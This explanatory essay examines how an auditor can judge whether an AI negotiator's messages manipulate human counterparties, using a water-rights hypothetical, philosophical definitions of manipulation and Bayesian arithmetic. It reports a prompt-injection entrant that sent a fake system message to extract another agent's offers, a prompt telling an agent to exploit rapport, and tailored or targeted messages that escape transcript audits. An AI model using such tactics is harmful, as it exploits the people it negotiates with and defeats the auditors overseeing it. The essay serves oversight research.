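# Judging whether an AI negotiator's messages manipulate when the answer depends on who receives them

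## The negotiator, the principals, the auditor and the argument

An AI negotiator is software, today usually a large language model with instructions, that bargains in ordinary language for whoever deploys it. It makes offers, answers counteroffers, gives reasons and closes deals. When the other side is a person, its messages change what that person believes and accepts, as negotiation is meant to do. But some messages do this by exploiting the person, and anyone who supervises the system, such as its owner, a regulator or a court, will want to catch those. The natural method is to read the transcripts and look for lies, threats and false urgency.

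One argument holds that even careful reading can't always show whether a message manipulates, because the same sentence can inform one person and exploit another. A negotiator that understands people well may be able to foresee which will happen, while someone who has only the transcript cannot.

### Who sees what

The argument involves three roles. The negotiator bargains with several human parties, each in a separate private conversation, and pursues its own aim or its owner's. The human parties are called principals because each has the final say over their own side of the deal, including whether to accept it. In law and economics, a principal is the person an agent serves, but this negotiator does not serve the principals. The auditor is a separate party that checks the negotiator's conduct, and could be a regulator's inspector or a second AI system that scans transcripts.

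Each principal sees only their own conversation, so they can't compare it with what the negotiator wrote to anyone else. The auditor sees the logs of all the conversations. The negotiator has all the conversations too, along with information from its owner that the auditor doesn't have, such as background on the principals, the results of past deals, and the price at which the owner would walk away. It can also use what it learns from one principal in its conversation with the next. Saying that the negotiator "knows" something about a principal means only that the information is available to it and can change what it writes.

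### AI negotiation in 2026

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the biggest public test of such agents so far. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2026, describes that test in full. It was a competition whose organisers recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts, the plain-language instructions that steer an agent, and then ran the resulting agents against one another in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round the agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They earned credit for the value they captured, the value they created jointly with the other side, the impression they left and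 their speed.

Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score each prompt for warmth and dominance. They found that warm agents earned more points overall because they reached deals more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more in those deals, but they also reached more impasses. An agent that was warm enough to keep the other side talking and still pressed for its own advantage would combine the two strengths.

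In the prompt for "Therapist 2.0", one entrant told the agent that it was a therapist, not a negotiator, and that building rapport mattered above everything else. The entrant then told it to use "every bit of knowledge you gained from active listening" to extract all the value it could. MIT Sloan reports that the agent reached deals, claimed value for itself and left its counterparts with a good impression. The exploitative part an auditor would look for was in the prompt. Across the competition, the transcripts of warm agents contained more questions, gratitude and positive language, none of which is a mark of misconduct.

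Every counterpart in the competition was also an AI agent, though, so the results show what designers ask for and what works on language models, but not how Therapist 2.0 would affect a person. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the agents' satisfaction ratings with human ones and found a correlation of 0.576, but satisfaction after a negotiation doesn't show whether anyone's judgement was impaired during it.

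By contrast, another successful entrant, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means inserting text into a conversation so that another AI system treats it as an instruction. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system message, asking for the counterpart's opening, middle and final offers and giving an assurance that the answers would stay hidden from the sender. The agent could see the answers and used them to push for better terms. Anyone can find this trick by reading the log, because the false assurance is in the text.

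Even people with a real stake in the outcome may fail to notice that they did badly. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of its employees. The agents struck 186 real deals. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, 4.05 against 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant balanced. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker in the other, 11 preferred what the weaker one got them. The participants were volunteers from a single company, and their agents read the other side's messages for them, but the results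 are still a reason not to wait for complaints. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a similar disadvantage in retail bargaining, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have with evenly matched ones.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used negotiation exercises from MBA courses to compare a frontier model with trained business school students, and the model matched or exceeded them. That is a high standard, but it is not yet that of the superhuman negotiator in the argument, which reads and influences people better than any human can.

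Skill at bargaining also need not come from insight into the other party. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents information about what the other side valued. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals as a result. Opening offers had much more influence on the final terms.

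Sometimes an agent knows little about the person it represents from the start. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat with each of them. The agent's ranking of ten books matched the employee's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

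NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. An auditor in 2026 therefore has no settled code to apply and has to start by asking what makes a message manipulative.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose a regional water company wants to buy two towns' water rights, which are legal entitlements to draw a set amount of water from a river. Ana represents one town and Ben the other. The company's AI negotiator talks with each of them in a private chat and tells both, truthfully, that three towns that held out last year ended up with less.

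Ana takes it as one fact among many. She sets it beside her council's own valuation of the water and goes on bargaining.

Some years ago Ben spent months on a sale that collapsed and left his town with nothing, and the memory still frightens him. He has a good alternative, because a neighbouring irrigation district has offered to lease the water. But to pursue the lease he would have to hold out against the company, and he can no longer face that. He lets the district's offer lapse and signs with the company.

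Ben never mentions the failed sale in the chat, so it doesn't appear in the log, but it does appear in the company's briefing file. The negotiator may have chosen the sentence because of Ben's history, or it may send that sentence to every town. The first would be tailoring, which means choosing a message because of what one knows about the person who will receive it. An auditor who compares the logs finds no sign of tailoring, because the words are the same in both chats.

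The content of the message is what the words state, and it is the same for Ana and Ben. The effect is what the message does to a particular person's beliefs, feelings and choices. Researchers often measure part of this effect as a belief shift. They ask people to rate how strongly they believe something before and after a conversation, usually from 0 to 100, and take the difference. Checking the content is not enough to determine the effect, because a true statement can have a harmful effect and a false one can have none.

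The lease was Ben's outside option, meaning what he would have if he made no deal with the company. A person with a good outside option can refuse a poor offer without losing much, so much of a negotiator's leverage depends on whether the other side has one. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes Jared Curhan, one of the organisers of the PNAS competition, as saying that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other side treats it coldly. Ben's alternatives became poor only when he let the lease go, which gave the company leverage even though none of its messages had been cold.

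Persuasion is the broad term for changing what people believe or choose by communicating with them, and most of it is unobjectionable. An engineer who shows Ana new measurements of the river persuades her. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works through a weakness in someone's thinking or feeling instead of giving them something to weigh, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. Often the weakness is a cognitive bias, a tendency to misjudge in a particular direction. For example, people commonly give a vivid personal memory more weight than it deserves, as Ben seems to have done with his memory of the collapsed sale. Manipulation can also work through a mistaken belief or a strong emotion.

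Saying that the message changed Ben's choice means comparing that choice with a baseline. The baseline can be what he would have believed or chosen without the message, or after a fair presentation of the same facts. These two baselines can lead to different judgments. If Ana becomes slightly more cautious on hearing about the three towns, she has moved from where she would have been without the message, but she may be just where a fair presentation would have put her. In that case it is hard to see what she could complain about. Ben, who gave up a good lease, plausibly ended up far from both baselines.

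### The argument in five steps

A message-level audit judges the negotiator's words alone, without facts about the person who received them. A recipient model describes a particular person well enough to predict how a message will change their beliefs, feelings and choices.

1. Whether a message manipulates depends partly on facts about the recipient. The sentence about the three towns informed Ana and, on the face of it, exploited Ben's fear.
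2. A message-level audit lacks those facts. It has the sentence, twice, and it does not have the failed sale.
3. A superhuman negotiator can estimate those facts better than the auditor can. It has the briefing file and both conversations, and it is better than any human at working out from them how Ben will react.
4. So some messages that the negotiator could know to be manipulative look the same to the auditor as harmless ones.
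5. The auditor therefore needs a recipient model, or must judge something other than the message.

The first two steps alone show that a message-level audit cannot distinguish Ben's case from Ana's. But they do not rule out that nobody can, in which case what happened to Ben would be bad luck, like a stranger's remark that happens to upset him. The claim about superhuman negotiators adds that the negotiator can distinguish the two cases. The negotiator does not have to predict Ben's reaction perfectly, only better than the auditor does. The modelling gap is the difference between how well the negotiator and the auditor can predict a principal's reaction.

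"Could know" in the fourth step refers to the negotiator's capacity, regardless of its intent. It applies to a negotiator that could have worked out how Ben would react but never did, as well as to one that planned the whole thing. The step also covers only some messages. For example, Inject+Voss's assurance that the answers would stay hidden is false whoever receives it, so an auditor who has the log can catch it without knowing anything about the recipient.

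At the last step, the auditor has two options. The first is to learn enough about Ben to predict how the sentence would affect him, which may require knowing about the failed sale, his state of mind and the lease. The second is to set aside Ben's psychology and examine what he believed before and after the chat, how the deal he signed compares with the lease he gave up, or what the company let its negotiator know about him.

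## What definitions of manipulation require an auditor to know

The argument's first step is that whether a message manipulates depends partly on facts about its recipient. The case of Ana and Ben made this look obvious because it relied on a rough definition of manipulation as influence that works through a weakness. But under some of philosophers' more precise definitions, Ben's fear matters only because the negotiator had a file on it.

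The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as getting around or damaging a person's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure. Noggle has himself defended two of the accounts. Other philosophers, such as Shlomo Cohen, doubt that a strict definition exists. In Cohen's view, features like hiddenness and the exploitation of vulnerabilities make an influence more or less manipulative, and no single feature is decisive.

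Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but an auditor only needs to ask what evidence would settle Ben's case under each account, and whether that evidence is about Ben or the negotiator.

### Hidden influence and interference with reasons

The idea that manipulators bypass reasoning, taken literally, fits little besides subliminal advertising as people imagine it. Ben did reason about his decision, though badly. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) proposed an influential milder version, on which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. To apply this, an auditor has to find out what Ben noticed. If he thought he was weighing the odds coolly, the fear's influence was hidden. If he knew that the sentence had brought back the memory of the failed sale, and that this was why he wanted to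 sign, the influence wasn't hidden, so on this account nobody manipulated him.

Radim Belohrad holds instead that manipulators conceal their purpose by projecting intentions that differ from their real ones. The auditor then has to compare the negotiator's real aim with the aim Ben thought it had. Ben knew that the company wanted his town's water, but he may not have known that it had a file on the worst year of his working life.

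Neither version easily accounts for guilt trips and nagging, because the target usually notices the tactic and knows its purpose. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk also rejects the view that manipulation is always hidden.

Massimo Renzo (2025) does not require concealment. He defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. To apply this definition, the auditor needs to know what reasons Ben had, such as what the lease would have paid and how much risk his town could bear, and how he reasoned from them. The auditor also needs evidence that the negotiator interfered on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "reasons" is also ambiguous. If the irrigation district was going broke without Ben knowing, he had an objective reason to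 sell, but his beliefs gave him a good subjective reason to hold out.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a medical case that is the closest in this literature to Ana and Ben. A doctor thinks a treatment would be wasted on a ninety-year-old patient who wants every available treatment. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, and she declines. She would still have wanted it if the doctor had said that 90 percent survive. The wording undermines her reasoning because someone who values treatment that much shouldn't give it up over a choice of phrase. A patient who already had doubts could hear the same sentence and decline without any failure of reasoning.

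Gorin argues that manipulation need not damage anyone's reasoning. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and until then gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust them. Gorin counts this as manipulation even though you respond well to each message. An auditor couldn't detect it from any fact about you and would need to know the plan. Similarly, an AI in a long negotiation could send weeks of accurate market reports so that the principal won't check an important false one later.

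### Faulty by whose standard?

Trickery accounts of manipulation treat deception as one kind of trickery. A manipulator may deceive someone into a false belief, but may also induce an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or get the target to dwell on something of little relevance. Noggle's 1996 version defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Ben's fear looks like a good example, since it was out of proportion to the risk and drew his attention away from the lease.

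Noggle's definition of manipulation uses the influencer's own ideals for the other person's mental states, so an auditor applying it has to know what the influencer considers ideal. Jason Hanna and others hold that the mental state must actually be faulty, which requires the auditor to assess the mental state itself.

Suppose the lease is as good as it looks, but according to a mistaken credit report in the company's file, the irrigation district is about to fail. Going by that file, alarm is warranted and signing is sensible. If the negotiator uses the three towns to alarm Ben, it is trying to bring him closer to what its information supports, which isn't manipulation on Noggle's account. On an objective standard it may count as manipulation, because Ben ends up more frightened than the real risk warrants.

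In the reverse case, the district really is failing, but the file describes the lease as sound. If the negotiator uses the sentence to scare Ben off, it is trying to make him more afraid than its own information warrants. That is manipulative on Noggle's account, even though Ben's fear happens to match the danger. An auditor who knew everything about Ben and the district but had never seen the file would get both cases wrong by Noggle's standard.

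There are good reasons to judge manipulation by the sender's view. Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that this keeps manipulation parallel to deception, which depends on what the deceiver takes to be true. It also avoids the need to define objective norms for emotions, which would help an auditor who has no standard for how frightened a town's representative ought to be. But judging by the sender's view requires the auditor to establish what the negotiator had reason to believe.

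*You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft by Barnhill, narrows Noggle's definition. Making someone fall short of an ideal is manipulation only if it is done in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or likely to be in the circumstances. The draft still measures the shortfall by the manipulator's ideals. The definition Barnhill published in 2014, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no longer specifies whose ideals apply, and the encyclopedia reports Barnhill's view that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. Under either version, an auditor has to know Ben's interests, including his outside option.

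Some of the facts that matter on these accounts concern the decision the recipient faces, rather than anything private or psychological. In one of Barnhill's pairs of cases, a homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that buyers will warm to the place, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. The smell is the same in both cases, and people are presumably just as sensitive to it, but a pleasant smell is a good reason to buy a cookie and a poor reason to buy a house.

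### Pressure, supposed weakness and carelessness

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it because they are intimidated, not because they are convinced. They could have refused, but it would have been awkward. A patient who doesn't care what the doctor thinks would feel little pressure, so an auditor has to know how hard it would have been for the person who received the message to refuse.

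The sentence about the three towns doesn't attach a penalty to refusing, unless the company itself made those towns worse off by cutting its offers to anyone who delayed. In that case the sentence is both a true report and a warning, and the evidence is in the company's pricing records. Finding no pressure wouldn't clear the company, though, because most philosophers in this group claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

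Joel Rudinow (1978) defines attempted manipulation as an attempt to influence someone through deception or by playing on a "supposed weakness". The word "supposed" means that the sender must believe the weakness exists, but it need not exist. An auditor applying this definition would want the briefing file and some evidence that the negotiator acted on it.

Klenk's own account defines manipulation as careless influence. Influence is manipulative if it fails either of two conditions. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target. The second is that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons to that person. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act on their reasons because they recognise them. Both arguments and displays of emotion can do this.

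To test the first condition, an auditor would ask what the negotiator would have sent if the three towns had no bearing on Ben's decision. If it would have sent the same sentence because that sentence closes deals, the condition fails. Klenk suggests causal models for such questions, which are easier to answer for software than for a human negotiator because an auditor can rerun software with the facts changed.

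Whether the second condition is met depends on the recipient, since a sentence that reveals reasons to Ana may reveal none to Ben. Read literally, the condition is also harsh, because a negotiator that sincerely tried to explain the risks but wasn't understood would count as a manipulator. That fits badly with Klenk's remark that someone who cares about the process does not seem manipulative. A later version, which Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* presents as the "indifference view", avoids this problem. It defines manipulating as striving for effect while being indifferent to whether the influence reveals reasons, which depends on the sender alone.

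Applied to a single message, the accounts call for this evidence:

| Account | Facts about the recipient | Facts about the sender | Does an attempt without effect count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | What they noticed, and could easily have noticed, about how the message affected them | Little; on Belohrad's version, the real purpose | No, there must be an influence |
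| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Their reasons, and how they responded to them | Intention to make them fall short | No, there must be interference |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Sometimes none | Why the sender chose this means | No, though the sender's final aim can fail |
| Trickery by the sender's standard (Noggle 1996) | None, except as the sender sees them | What the sender took to be true and fitting | Yes |
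| Trickery by an objective standard (Hanna) | Whether their state was faulty | Intention to influence | No |
| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | Their interests, and whether they fell short of the ideals | Intention to influence; in the draft, also the sender's own ideals | No, "manipulate" is a success term |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | How hard it was for them to refuse | What costs the sender attached to refusing | Not in their example, where the patient gives way |
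| Supposed weakness (Rudinow) | None | What weakness the sender supposed and played on | Yes, as attempted manipulation |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Whether the method would reveal reasons to them; none on the later version | What the sender would have done otherwise | Yes, because the choice of method decides |

### Hard cases

Suppose the company's file mixes up the two towns and records the failed sale under Ana's name. The negotiator picks the sentence to frighten her. Ana has no memory of such a sale, so she treats the sentence as one fact among many and goes on bargaining. Rudinow would call this attempted manipulation. It is also manipulative on Klenk's account, and on Noggle's if the fear would have been excessive given the negotiator's information. Barnhill, who uses "manipulate" only for attempts that succeed, would say that the negotiator tried and failed. A perfect recipient model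 of Ana would mislead an auditor looking for attempts, because it would correctly predict that the sentence was harmless to her.

Auditors often take guilt appeals in a text as a sign of manipulation. Barnhill also gives two cases of these. In one, a father who thinks his daughter's holiday in Brazil costs too much keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels. In the other, the daughter has embezzled money, and he keeps telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels very guilty both times, but only the holiday case is manipulation, because the father believes she deserves to feel guilty about the theft.

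The negotiator could produce such a pair with a single sentence. Suppose it writes to both towns that its customers are relying on people to keep their word. Ben had promised in writing not to talk to other buyers before June, and then he talked to the irrigation district. Ana promised nothing but feels guilty easily. On an objective standard, some guilt is fitting for Ben and none for Ana, because Ben made his promise in a signed letter, which an auditor can obtain. The auditor needs to know about the recipient's psychology only to judge how much guilt is too much, or how hard guilt made it to refuse. On a pressure account, that difficulty may matter even when the guilt is deserved.

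A target can see through a tactic and still give in to it. The daughter in the holiday case might know exactly what her father is doing and cancel anyway. In a similar example from Rudinow, a man accuses his wife of seducing him to keep him home from a poker game, and she admits it at once. Rudinow and Barnhill both count this as manipulation. If Ben writes "you're trying to scare me" in the chat and then signs, the verdict on the negotiator stays the same under most of the accounts, but under the hidden-influence account it has not manipulated him. A company that relied on that account could protect itself by printing a warning above each message, but the warning would not help someone in Ben's position.

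Biases can also push people in the right direction. Suppose Ana begins too confident that holding out will work. The story of the three towns is vivid, so she gives it more weight than it deserves, which happens to bring her close to the truth. Gorin describes a doctor who uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her own considered judgment. The framing effect is people's tendency to judge the same facts differently when the wording changes. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient and does nothing wrong in doing so.

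Noggle's 1996 account supports the opposite conclusion. In a passage Barnhill quotes, Noggle says that describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is a form of counselling, even though it isn't a rational argument. By that standard, the negotiator was counselling Ana if it chose the story to correct her overconfidence. Renzo's account is stricter, because it holds that a person who does the right thing for the wrong reason has still fallen short. Barnhill's might be too, since giving vivid stories too much weight is *typically* bad for people, even if it helped Ana this once. An audit that scored only the accuracy of Ana's final belief would pass the message without addressing any of these disagreements.

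### A negotiator without intentions

Nearly every account so far mentions what the sender intended, believed or cared about, and it isn't clear that software does any of those things. According to Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, most philosophers working on the topic say a manipulator must intend to get the target to do something while showing too little concern for the target as an agent. An algorithm seems to have no intentions, and its creators may not have intended to manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise argues that AI systems can learn manipulative behaviour that their designers never intended.

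One response is to keep the intent requirement and conclude that machines don't manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson (2022) for the less strict position that full-blown manipulation requires intent but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. Klenk's account fits machines more easily, because a system can lack concern for reasons without having any aims of its own. One can also trace the fault to designers who took too little care.

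The intention requirement was already doubtful for humans. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan can manipulate people without meaning to, then a machine's lack of a conscious plan doesn't show that it isn't manipulating anyone.

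Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes asking instead whether the influence was accidental. Suppose two negotiators both send Ben the sentence about the three towns, one because it comes next on a fixed list of facts, and the other because people who received it in past deals signed more often. Neither has to intend anything, but the sentence's effect on people explains why the second negotiator sent it. An auditor can investigate that explanation in training data and deal histories. The influence also doesn't have to be tailored to Ben to count as non-accidental. A negotiator could come to use a sentence because it frightens enough town representatives, without any person or system knowing about Ben's failed sale.

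Sometimes the prompt shows what a person intended. The designer of Therapist 2.0 told the agent to turn what it learned by listening into bargaining advantage, so an auditor who had the prompt would not need to ask whether the agent itself intended anything. Intent is harder to judge when the only instruction is "close the deal". Under a standard that requires intent, a company that gave only that instruction would not be at fault, whatever happened to Ben, which is a strong practical reason to keep intent out of the standard.

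### How far the first step holds

The first step is that the same words, sent for the same purpose to two people, may manipulate only one of them. This holds as stated on the hidden-influence account, Renzo's account, Barnhill's account, and trickery accounts with an objective standard. It also holds for pressure wherever people differ in how hard they find it to refuse, and for Klenk's original pair of conditions, but not for the indifference view. Gorin's example of the planned lie shows that facts about the recipient sometimes don't help an auditor decide whether a message manipulates.

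The step is false as stated under both Noggle's 1996 account and Rudinow's. If the negotiator had the same information about two principals and chose the same message for the same purpose, the verdict is the same for both, even if they react differently. Ben's past therefore matters only to the extent that it was recorded in the file.

That weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the transcript contains neither the file nor the memory, so a message-level audit fails either way. But a regulator can demand a company's briefing files, prompts and deal histories in a way that it cannot demand Ben's state of mind. The modelling gap also matters less on these accounts, because a negotiator with a crude picture of Ben can still try to exploit a weakness it wrongly attributes to him. An auditor looking for attempts therefore does not have to understand Ben better than the negotiator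 does. The auditor has to find out what the negotiator took Ben to be like, and whether that is why it sent the sentence.

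## How one message can inform one person and mislead another

Several definitions of manipulation compare how a person reacted to a message with how they should have reacted. Probability theory makes that comparison exact, given a few numbers. The numbers for Ana and Ben are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones.

### Ana's and Ben's arithmetic

Both towns must judge the same uncertain claim, that waiting will leave them worse off than signing now. A person's prior is the probability they give this claim before a message arrives, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which measures the message's strength as evidence, is the chance of getting that message if the claim is true divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the message is no evidence either way.

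Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, connects the three. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose signing too early would be as bad for a town as waiting too long. The town should then sign if the chance that waiting hurts is at least 0.5. Ana and Ben both start by putting that chance at 0.3, which is what the evidence supports before the negotiator writes to them. The chance that the negotiator has a story like that of the three towns to tell is 0.75 if waiting hurts and 0.5 if it doesn't. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75/0.5, or 1.5.

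Ana's prior odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 0.64, or a probability of 0.64/1.64 = 0.39, and she rightly refuses. Ben gives vivid cases too much weight and treats the ratio as 4. His odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of 1.71/2.71 = 0.63, and he signs.

An auditor who measured Ben's belief shift would find 33 points. The message justified 9 of them, and the other 24 came from his bias. The auditor needs both Ben's prior and the true ratio to separate the two.

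Whether someone signs does not reliably show whether the message misled them. A representative who started at a probability of 0.45 would have prior odds of 0.82. Correct updating would raise those odds to 1.23, a probability of 0.55, and the representative would sign without having made a mistake.

Ben's bias could have helped him. Suppose he had started at 0.1, which is too optimistic about waiting. His prior odds would be 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Treating the ratio as 4 would raise them to 0.44, a probability of 0.31. Correct updating would raise them to only 0.17, a probability of 0.14. The evidence supports 0.39, so the biased Ben would end up closer to that figure than an unbiased one. Because the effect of the bias depends on where Ben starts, a recipient model that included only his tendency to overweight vivid cases would not capture it.

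### The rule behind the message

The ratio of 1.5 depends on how often the negotiator would have had such a story to tell. Now suppose the company has dealt with so many towns that it can always find three that held out and lost. The probability of the message is then 1 whether or not waiting hurts, so the true ratio is 1 and Ana should have stayed at her prior of 0.3. Her move to 0.39 was a mistake too, even though everything she read was true and her arithmetic was correct.

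Between these extremes, the sentence's strength as evidence can vary widely. Suppose twelve towns held out last year. If waiting is a bad bet, each independently had a 60 percent chance of ending up with less, and if it isn't, a 40 percent chance. Suppose first that the negotiator picked three of the twelve at random and all three had lost. The likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, so anyone who started with a 0.3 probability that waiting is a bad bet should raise it to 0.59 and sign.

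Suppose instead that the negotiator searched all twelve for any three that had lost. It would find them 99.7 percent of the time if waiting is a bad bet and 91.7 percent of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.09, so the posterior should be 0.32. The negotiator could write the same sentence in both cases.

Besides the message and the recipient, the auditor needs to know the rule the negotiator used to choose its messages, including what it would have written if the facts had been different. The auditor can learn a little about this rule from logs, by checking whether the negotiator ever tells anyone about a town that held out and did better. The prompts and the file of past deals are more useful.

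Choosing which true facts to present is normal. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), a mathematical study of this kind of persuasion, gives the example of an employer who asks for at most three letters of recommendation. The employer knows that applicants choose their best three and can discount the praise. Ana could discount the negotiator's story in the same way if she knew how many towns the company had to choose from. Ben would sign regardless, because he reacts to how vivid the story is and not to how the negotiator found it.

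### A limit on reading the text

Suppose that a share p of town representatives, say 30 percent, are enough like Ben that the sentence makes them sign when they shouldn't, and that this counts as manipulating them. An auditor who uses only the text has to give every copy of the sentence the same verdict. That verdict will be wrong for a share p of the representatives if the auditor passes the sentence, or for the remaining 1 − p if the auditor flags it.

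Flagging some copies at random doesn't help. If the auditor flags each copy with probability q, the error rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at one of the two ends, where the auditor passes everything or flags everything. The lowest possible error rate is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p. With p = 0.3, the best rule passes the sentence and is wrong for 30 of every 100 recipients. Reading the sentence more skillfully can't reduce that number, and a real detector may well do worse.

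The limit is severe only for messages that affect people differently. If p is close to 0 or 1, the text alone is nearly enough to judge the message. A polite greeting harms almost nobody, while a false assurance that someone's answers will stay secret wrongs almost everyone who relies on it. Whether many messages fall in between is an empirical question. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers have disputed whether different groups respond differently to the same message, although most accept that targeted messages can persuade.

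Under definitions based on the sender's intent, p would be the share of copies that the negotiator sent to exploit a weakness it thought the recipient had. The arithmetic is the same, because that intent can't be read from the wording either.

Targeting makes the auditor's job harder. The figure of 0.3 describes town representatives in general. If the negotiator can identify the susceptible ones and sends the sentence only to them, p is 1 among the recipients, and an auditor who still relies on 0.3 wrongly passes every copy. An auditor who knew about the targeting could flag every copy and always be right. But if an honest company sent the sentence to everyone, flagging every copy would be wrong 70 times in 100.

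An auditor might reasonably consider a missed case of manipulation worse than a false alarm. With p = 0.3, flagging is the better policy if a miss is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. Switching to flagging changes which mistakes the auditor makes, but the auditor still can't tell Ben from Ana.

Reading the principals' replies can help, because it lets the auditor divide the recipients into groups with different values of p. If Ben had written that he couldn't go through another failed sale, the auditor would have had good reason to worry about him in particular, but he wrote nothing like that.

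### Persuading someone who makes no mistakes

A sender can also gain from persuading someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the sender wants. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica (2019) defines as influencing behaviour by providing information to people who understand how that information came about.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

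An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. At that probability she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. In the other 40 percent of cases she knows that the defendant is innocent. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

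The likelihood ratio of the incriminating result is 1/(3/7), or about 2.33, which is exactly enough to raise someone's estimate of the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5. The prosecutor allows as many false alarms as the judge will tolerate.

It is hard to call the judge a victim of manipulation. She knows the prosecutor's aim and method, and she draws the right conclusion from what she sees. She is also no worse off than she would be with no information. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70 percent of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, she acquits 40 percent of defendants, all of them innocent, and convicts 60 percent, half of them guilty, so she is still right 70 percent of the time. She would do better with a full investigation, which would let her decide every case correctly. The innocent defendants she convicts are the ones who suffer.

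The judge therefore has little reason to complain under the hidden-influence account or Renzo's. There is more reason under Gorin's account, where it matters why the prosecutor chose this investigation, because the prosecutor chose it to produce convictions.

Ana and Ben have less protection than the judge. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. The water company in the example has no duty to mention towns that held out and did better, and its negotiator doesn't explain how it picks its stories. The negotiator is more like the senders in older models by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, who can't lie but can withhold information.

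That extra freedom would not help the company against a perfect reasoner. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can't commit to full reporting never gains more from such a receiver than one who can. If towns start with a 0.3 probability that waiting will hurt, and it does hurt in 30 percent of cases, information alone can make at most 60 percent of perfectly rational representatives sign. With people like Ben and enough sad stories, the company could get signatures every time. If an auditor found that 80 percent had signed, they could infer that some had misjudged the evidence, but not which ones. The inference assumes that the auditor has the right prior and that nothing else, such as a better price, changed the representatives' minds.

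### What knowing the recipient is worth

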